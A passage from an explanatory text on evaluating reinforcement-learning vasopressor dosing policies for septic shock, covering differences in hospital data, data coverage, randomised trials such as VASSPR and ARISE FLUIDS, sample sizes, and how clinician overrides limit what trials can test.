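Two hospitals can treat identical patients but record different data. Data extraction can also differ between studies. In OVISS, 1% of MIMIC-IV patients are recorded as being on a ventilator at the onset of shock. Zhang and colleagues, using the same database, report 88–98% in their three treatment groups. The two studies selected patients differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. They probably also extracted ventilation differently. Ventilation was one of the rule's inputs, so the rule may have counted many ventilated patients as breathing on their own.

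The definition of shock can vary too. Murray and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably identify septic shock in MIMIC-IV and eICU by the standard criteria, which include a lactate above 2 mmol/L. The median first lactate in OVISS was 1.8 mmol/L in both databases, so more than half of these patients were below the threshold when first measured, although some may have crossed it at another time.

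Even doses may be recorded differently across hospitals. In *Hemodynamic effects of adjunct arginine vasopressin to norepinephrine in septic shock*, a multicentre registry, one centre had recorded norepinephrine as its tartrate salt, which about doubles the number. After conversion, three of that centre's patients no longer met the registry's minimum dose. Without the correction, a policy would have learned from treatment starts at a dose those patients never reached.

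Some hospitals may not record an important factor. *Multiply Robust Federated Estimation of Targeted Average Treatment Effects* (2023) notes that most methods for combining data from several sites assume every site records the same confounders, and that this is rarely true. A team that keeps only the variables common to all its hospitals may gain vasopressor records but lose the lactate measurements it needs to interpret them.

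The vasopressin registry enrolled patients only once they were on at least 0.25 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Adding centres under the same rule can't show what happens when clinicians start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.10 µg/kg/min.

Data from many hospitals can still include few relevant patients. The eICU database supplied 208 of the 232 hospitals in OVISS but only 6% of the patients, and fewer than one patient per hospital received vasopressin. Zhang and colleagues narrowed 200,859 eICU stays to 568 eligible patients, 90 of whom received vasopressin. Their estimate of vasopressin's effect on mortality in eICU was +6 points, with an interval from −30 to +25.

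For evaluating a policy of early vasopressin, adding UCSF's data is more useful than adding another hospital like UPMC, provided UCSF and UPMC recorded norepinephrine doses in the same way. UCSF clinicians started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.60 at UPMC, so UCSF's records contain many more starts at low doses relative to its size. But OVISS used UCSF to train the rule and the other hospitals to test it, so the test data had the fewest examples of starts at low norepinephrine doses, which were the examples most needed to test the rule.

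Moving a policy from intensive care to the emergency department is an extreme case of applying it to different patients. Suppose 1,000 emergency patients have slightly low blood pressure after a litre of fluid. With more fluid, 800 recover and go to an ordinary ward. The other 200 go to intensive care, where half receive a vasopressor.

An intensive-care database contains only those 200 patients, and its coverage looks excellent because 100 were treated and 100 were not. A policy trained on it might reasonably recommend a vasopressor for that blood pressure. In the emergency department, the policy would give the same advice for all 1,000 patients, including the 800 who needed only fluid and are missing from the training data. The recorded patient states can be identical in both places, so the software would give no warning.

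Emergency records add the missing patients but not necessarily the missing treatment. If emergency clinicians nearly always try fluid first, the new records show how the 800 patients do on fluid but not how they would do on norepinephrine. The Korean emergency registry described earlier did include patients who got vasopressors early, so some emergency data can add coverage, but those patients were sicker from the start. Emergency records also contain different measurements. A patient who arrived 40 minutes ago may have one lactate result and no record of urine output, so a policy that expects four-hour summaries would not have comparable inputs.

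### Testing whether a new dataset adds coverage

Before negotiating for another hospital's records, a team can ask for a small table of counts. It lists the treatments its policy would give, finds those with too few patients in the existing data, and asks how many patients at the new hospital were in those states and how many got the treatment. The share of the policy's decisions that a dataset $D$ supports is

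$$C(D)=\sum_s p(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbf 1\,[N_D(s,a)>n_{\min}],$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of decisions made in state $s$ at the hospital that would use the policy, and $N_D$ here counts distinct patients.

The team calculates $C$ for the combined records, then recalculates it using the old counts multiplied by the ratio of the new total number of patients to the old total. The second figure is the value of $C$ if the added patients had been treated in the same way as the original ones. If the first figure is no higher than the second, the new hospital contributes only more patients.

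Suppose a policy would start norepinephrine in two equally common states. Clinicians start it in 1% of patients in the first state and never in the second, and the minimum count is 20.

| Records (invented) | Patients in each state | Starts, first state | Starts, second state | Decisions supported | Expected from size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing hospital | 400 | 4 | 0 | 0% | – |
| With ten more hospitals that have the same habits | 4,400 | 44 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
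| With one more hospital that starts in 10% of patients | 800 | 44 | 40 | 100% | 0% |

The ten hospitals help only in the first state, where the gap was due to chance. In the second, one hospital with a different treatment habit would help more than all ten.

If the new records pass this test, the team should check that both hospitals record doses, times and key measurements in the same way, and that patients on usual care in the same state have similar mortality at both. It should also find out why the new hospital starts the drug earlier. If clinicians there follow a protocol for starting norepinephrine at a certain blood pressure, their treated patients will be much like the untreated ones at the other hospital. If individual clinicians instead choose the patients who look worst, the new records will have their own confounding by indication.

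## Testing the less common treatment in randomised trials

Even at a hospital that starts vasopressors early, clinicians choose which patients get them. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments at random with probabilities fixed in advance, so a patient who would almost never receive an early vasopressor in ordinary care can have a 50% chance of getting one.

### Coverage by design

In a trial that assigns two treatments with equal probability, the behaviour policy for the assignment is

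$$\mu(a\mid h)=\tfrac12$$

for both treatments and every enrolled patient, whatever their history $h$. The trial therefore covers both treatments in every kind of patient it enrols. Mottled skin and other unrecorded signs can't influence the assignment, so on average they are equally common in both groups. The researchers also know the probability exactly and don't need to estimate how clinicians behave.

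The same data can evaluate policies that the trial wasn't designed to test. If a policy $\pi$ chooses between the two treatments using characteristics $x_i$ measured before randomisation, and $A_i$ is the treatment assigned, its value is approximately

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac2n\sum_i \mathbf 1[A_i=\pi(x_i)]\,R_i .$$

About half the patients match any such policy, and each has a weight of 2. Of 400 patients in the invented state where clinicians start a vasopressor 5% of the time, about 200 would match a policy that always starts one. In the hospital records, only 20 matched on that first decision.

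This advantage fades if researchers randomise every decision separately. After three decisions an eighth of the patients still match the policy, and after 12 only one in 4,096 do. With 25 possible treatments, 16 of 400 patients would match on the first decision and probably none would match on both of the first two. To test a full dosing policy, researchers need to randomise patients to the whole policy or to usual care. Everyone in the first group then matches the policy, as long as clinicians follow it.

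Trials can enrol only patients for whom clinicians accept either treatment. If no clinician will randomise fairly stable patients to receive norepinephrine or not, the data will still include few such patients who received it.

### How many patients a trial needs

In the invented state, a team needed about 10,000 recorded patients to estimate mortality under the vasopressor course to within 5 percentage points. If the team instead randomises about 650 patients equally between two treatments and everyone follows the assignment, about 325 receive the course, which gives the same precision.

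The trial has to compare two groups, however, and both contribute sampling error. With 325 patients in each group and mortality near 30%, the interval for the difference is about 7 points either way. The number needed in each group to detect a fall in mortality from $p_0$ to $p_1$, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}.$$

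For a fall from 30% to 25%, this gives about 1,250 per group.

That figure assumes assignment determines treatment for everyone, but some patients assigned to the drug don't get it, and some in the other group do. The difference in use between the groups is called separation. If it is 50 percentage points instead of 100, the measured benefit shrinks from five points to about 2.5, and the trial needs about 5,100 patients per group. Comparing patients by the treatment they received would avoid this dilution but bring back confounding by indication.

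### VASSPR and the timing of vasopressin

The Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial (VASSPR) tested when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the decision OVISS had studied from records. Intermountain Health ran it at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho from February 2024 to July 2025, and the results appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026, according to Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026).

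The trial compared two hospital guidelines. One recommended vasopressin once a patient's other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other recommended it at 0.4. Both used the same fixed vasopressin dose. Each hospital began with a randomly assigned guideline and switched guidelines every month, a design called a cluster crossover. Because every hospital used both guidelines, a hospital with unusually sick patients contributed to both groups. PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*, a summary of the design, notes that clinicians could depart from the month's guideline for any patient.

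The hospitals enrolled 3,959 adults, nearly twice the planned 2,050. Europa Press reports no significant difference in survival or recovery over 28 days. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the lower threshold.

Europa Press doesn't report death rates, a confidence interval or how many patients in each group received vasopressin. With about 1,980 patients per group and mortality of 30–40%, the confidence interval for the difference in mortality would be roughly 3 percentage points either way, or slightly wider if outcomes within a hospital were correlated. A non-significant result then means that the estimated difference was within about 3 points of zero.

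Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concludes that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient's shock gets worse before adding vasopressin. That is reasonable advice for the average patient in these hospitals, although a trial of this size can't rule out a small benefit or harm.

### Why VASSPR and OVISS might disagree

If the OVISS result was causal, it implied a fall in mortality of about 5 percentage points. VASSPR would rule out a fall that large between its two groups if it estimated a fall of less than about 2 points, or a rise. But VASSPR tested a dose threshold, whereas the OVISS rule also uses lactate, organ failure and other measurements.

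The rule and a fixed dose threshold often lead to different decisions. Kalimouttou and colleagues report that a quarter of the rule's vasopressin starts came at norepinephrine doses of 0.08 µg/kg/min or less, and another quarter at 0.45 or more. Under both VASSPR guidelines, clinicians wait below 0.1 and give vasopressin above 0.4, so at least half of the rule's starts came at doses where the trial's two guidelines agree. The rule might also pick out patients who benefit, while a fixed threshold groups them with patients whom early vasopressin harms, which would be compatible with an average effect near zero.

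Low separation could also explain the neutral result. Some patients never reach 0.1, and others pass 0.4 so quickly that they get vasopressin at nearly the same time under either guideline. In the eICU and UPMC data used for OVISS, about a quarter of patients were already at roughly 0.45 µg/kg/min or more when shock began. Clinicians' departures from the guideline would reduce separation further. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) found that clinicians at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin at 0.25 µg/kg/min followed it in 98 of 155 patients (63%).

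That study also shows how confounding could have produced the OVISS result. Patients treated according to the protocol had 31% mortality, against 53% for the others, and the adjusted odds of death were more than twice as high when care departed from the protocol (odds ratio 2.27, 1.08 to 4.85). Clinicians probably departed from it in patients who differed in ways the adjustment missed, since the exact threshold is unlikely to matter this much. De Nadal warns that confounding and timing could explain the association. The OVISS regression also compared care that agreed with a rule to care that didn't, so it could have the same bias.

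Researchers could test the OVISS rule further by applying it to the VASSPR patients. When a patient first reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min, the rule recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting. If the rule selects the right patients, those for whom it recommends vasopressin should have lower mortality in the months with the lower threshold, and the rest should have the same or higher mortality in those months. Both comparisons would be fair because the trial assigned each month's guideline at random. If the guideline had the same effect in both groups, this would be evidence against the rule selecting the right patients.

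The classification must use only measurements taken up to that moment, because the two guidelines can change everything measured afterwards. It would therefore test only the rule's first decision at 0.1, not its advice over the following hours.

### ARISE FLUIDS and earlier vasopressors

The ARISE FLUIDS trial tested immediate vasopressors in patients who would normally get more fluid first. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) enrolled 1,000 people in emergency departments at 51 sites in three countries. All had a lactate above 2 mmol/L and low blood pressure after receiving one to two litres of fluid.

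In the early-vasopressor group, clinicians stopped giving resuscitation fluid and started a vasopressor immediately, adding 250 mL of fluid at a time if needed. In the other group, they gave at most one more litre in the first hour and then 500 mL at a time. They added a vasopressor once they thought the patient had enough fluid or was not responding to it. The analysis included 963 patients, because 37 did not consent.

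| | Early vasopressors, less fluid | More fluid, later vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median time to vasopressor | 0.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Median fluid in the first 6 hours | 500 mL | 1,500 mL |
| Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Died by day 28 | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Died by day 90 | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) | 0.6% | 5.0% |

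Only about 10% of the patients were already on a vasopressor at randomisation, so the trial greatly increased early use. Clinicians followed the protocol closely, but the share of patients who received a vasopressor at any point differed by only 19 percentage points between the groups, because many patients in the fluids group later needed one. The trial therefore mostly compares timing and fluid volume.

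The relative risk of death by day 90 was 1.14 with early vasopressors (95% interval 0.85 to 1.54), which is compatible with anything from about 2.5 fewer to 6.6 more deaths per 100 patients. A clinician commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal objected that the main outcome hides these extra deaths. This is partly right, because patients who died counted as having zero days alive and out of hospital, but a median hardly changes when two more patients in every hundred have a value of zero. Another commenter suggested that generous fluid may give patients a substantially better chance of survival, but the interval is too wide to support that. The difference in pulmonary oedema is much clearer, although Peake and colleagues warn that clinicians knew each patient's group and may have reported oedema more readily after giving more fluid.

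The trial changed fluid and vasopressors together, so it can't separate their effects. It also left out many patients for whom a dosing policy would have to recommend doses. Of 2,080 eligible patients, 1,080 were not randomised, including patients whom clinicians considered unsuitable.

In ARISE FLUIDS, a large change in the same direction as the AI Clinician's policy did not reduce deaths, which makes the policy's estimated benefit even harder to believe. However, the trial did not test the policy itself, which adjusts doses to each patient's state.

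### Checking an estimator against a trial

Trials can also test the methods that estimate a policy's value from records. A team writes each arm of a trial as a policy, predicts its result from hospital records, and then compares the prediction with what happened. For ARISE FLUIDS, the steps would be:

1. Select recorded patients who would have met the trial's entry criteria, and start each record at the moment they met them.
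2. Write both arms as policies, including how often clinicians in the trial actually gave a vasopressor and when.
3. Weight the recorded patients so that their age, lactate and other starting characteristics match the trial's.
4. Estimate mortality under each policy with every method the team plans to use, and fix these predictions before comparing them with the trial.
5. Compare the predictions with the results for each arm and for the difference between them.

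Comparing predicted with observed mortality in each arm matters because errors in the two arms can cancel out in the difference between them. If a method predicts 26% and 24% mortality where the trial found 16% and 14%, it gets the 2-percentage-point difference right, but the patients in its data may differ from those in the trial.

Records that group times and doses too coarsely can make the test impossible. The median time to starting a vasopressor was 0.4 hours in one arm of the trial and 1.4 hours in the other. The AI Clinician's format uses four-hour windows, so it would show a vasopressor in the first window for most patients in both arms. It would also put 600 mL and 2,000 mL of fluid in the same top level. A team would need shorter windows and finer fluid levels to predict the trial's result.

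Even then, a trial can expose only large errors. The discrepancy between the predicted difference $\hat\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ and the trial's difference $\hat\Delta_{\text{trial}}$ has to be judged against the uncertainty in both:

$$z=\frac{\hat\Delta_{\text{rec}}-\hat\Delta_{\text{trial}}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{rec}}^2+\mathrm{SE}_{\text{trial}}^2}}.$$

Suppose a method predicts that early vasopressors lower 90-day mortality by 4 points, with a standard error of 3. The trial found a rise of 2 points, with a standard error of about 2.3. The estimates differ by 6 points, but $z$ is only −1.6, so chance could explain the difference.

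A method that always predicts no difference would pass a test against neutral trials, and heavy clipping of the weights pushes estimates towards no difference. The team should therefore also predict outcomes that differed between the trial arms, such as pulmonary oedema in ARISE FLUIDS.

Published emulations already provide some predictions. White, Costa-Pinto and colleagues (2025) used observational data to imitate a trial of early vasopressin in *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients*. Their paper came out the year before the VASSPR results, so they could not have adjusted their analysis to match the trial. Before comparing an emulation with a trial, a team has to check that both studied the same kind of patient. According to the *Online Resource 1. STROBE and TARGET Checklist* for another study of vasopressin timing, that study's results apply only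 to patients who received the drug, whereas VASSPR also included patients who never needed it.

In a stricter test, the team hides the trial's outcomes from the months with the lower threshold and predicts them from its records of the months with the higher one. In the higher-threshold months, patients got vasopressin at the lower threshold of 0.1 µg/kg/min only when clinicians departed from the guideline. These patients were probably few and unusually sick, so the estimator has the same problem as in ordinary hospital records. Patients in the two sets of months should be about equally sick, unlike the groups in Raghu and colleagues' similar test, so a large error would point to the method or to reasons for treatment that the records omit.

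If a method passes, we can place some trust in it for similar decisions in similar patients. But correctly predicting the effect of adding vasopressin to norepinephrine is weak evidence that the method can predict the effect of starting norepinephrine in patients who have never had a vasopressor.

### Before a trial of a full dosing policy

A dosing policy can fail even if its doses are right, so a team should test the software in stages before randomising patients.

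During silent running, the software receives live data and stores its recommendations, but clinicians don't see them. The team can check whether measurements arrive in time, since a database may list a lactate result at the time of the blood sample even though the laboratory reported it 40 minutes later. The team can also check how often the policy recommends starting a vasopressor. If it did so in 10% of windows in the historical records but does so in 25% of live ones, the inputs or the patients have changed. Clinicians can record why they did or didn't start a vasopressor, which captures some of the reasons missing from older databases.

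Running the policy silently, with its recommendations hidden from clinicians, adds almost no evidence about the rare treatment, because patients still receive ordinary care. Another 400 patients in the hypothetical patient state would add about 13 whose treatment matches the three-window vasopressor course.

In simulated cases, clinicians treat invented patients with and without the policy's advice. Some of the advice should be deliberately wrong, such as a vasopressor for a patient whose low reading came from a faulty sensor, so the team can see whether clinicians reject it. This stage measures how clinicians respond and gives a first estimate of how often they would follow advice to start a vasopressor early. It can't measure whether real patients would survive.

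In one design, clinicians see the policy's recommendations for real patients and decide whether to follow them. The team should begin with a small number of patients, have someone review every unusual dose promptly, and set stopping rules in advance. Comparing patients whose clinicians accepted the advice with those whose clinicians rejected it is no fairer than the comparison in the agreement plots described earlier.

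The trial randomly assigns patients, or whole hospitals for a month at a time, to the policy or to usual care. The team should not retrain the policy during the trial. A third group, treated according to a simple threshold rule, would show whether a hospital needs the learned policy.

A trial run as part of routine care can be large enough to test the less common treatment. VASSPR enrolled about 200 patients per hospital per year, while ARISE FLUIDS enrolled about five per site. Europa Press reports that Intermountain is already using the infrastructure built for VASSPR to launch more trials.

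Cleveland Clinic's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes the CASPER-Pilot, a prospective study that was recruiting 300 patients in March 2026. Decision-support software in the hospital's electronic records randomises patients to early or standard vasopressin. The timing depends on the norepinephrine dose, not on a learned policy, so the study won't show whether reinforcement learning improves dosing. It mainly aims to find out whether the software can produce two groups that start vasopressin at different times. The team will also measure how many patients start the drug within the assigned dose range. Developers of a learned policy would need both results to plan a larger trial.

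### How overrides bring the gap back

Clinicians must be able to reject unsafe advice, but they are most likely to reject advice that differs most from ordinary practice. For a sepsis policy, this is often advice to start a vasopressor in a fairly stable patient. A trial can therefore enrol thousands of patients and still include few who received that treatment.

Suppose a trial enrols patients in a state where the policy recommends a vasopressor but clinicians would otherwise start one 5% of the time. Mortality is 30% without the drug and 25% with it.

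| Patients in the advice group who receive the drug (invented numbers) | Difference in mortality between groups | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.75 points | 1,400 |
| 60% | 2.75 points | 4,200 |
| 25% | 1 point | 32,400 |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes the drug helps everyone equally. If clinicians accept the advice only for the patients who look worst, even a very large trial would mainly measure the drug's effect in those patients. The drug would remain untested in more stable patients, whom clinicians also leave untreated in ordinary care. Retraining the policy on the trial's records wouldn't fix this, because those records would have the same gap.

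A better approach is to ask for the clinician's judgement before randomisation. When the policy recommends a vasopressor that the clinician wasn't planning to give, the software prompts the clinician to state whether both choices would be acceptable. If so, the software randomises the patient. If not, the clinician treats the patient as usual, and the software records the reason.

Suppose the policy gives this advice for 10,000 patients and clinicians accept randomisation for 30% of them. The trial then has 1,500 patients per group, enough to detect the five-point benefit if nearly everyone follows the assignment. If the trial instead randomised all 10,000 and clinicians followed the advice for 30% of the patients assigned to it, the trial would need about 20,700 patients per group but have only 5,000.

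Clinicians can still override the assignment if a patient's condition changes, but they will probably do so less often because they have already agreed to both options. The result applies only to the 3,000 patients they were willing to randomise. The policy's advice remains untested for the other 7,000, so the software should leave the decision to the clinician.
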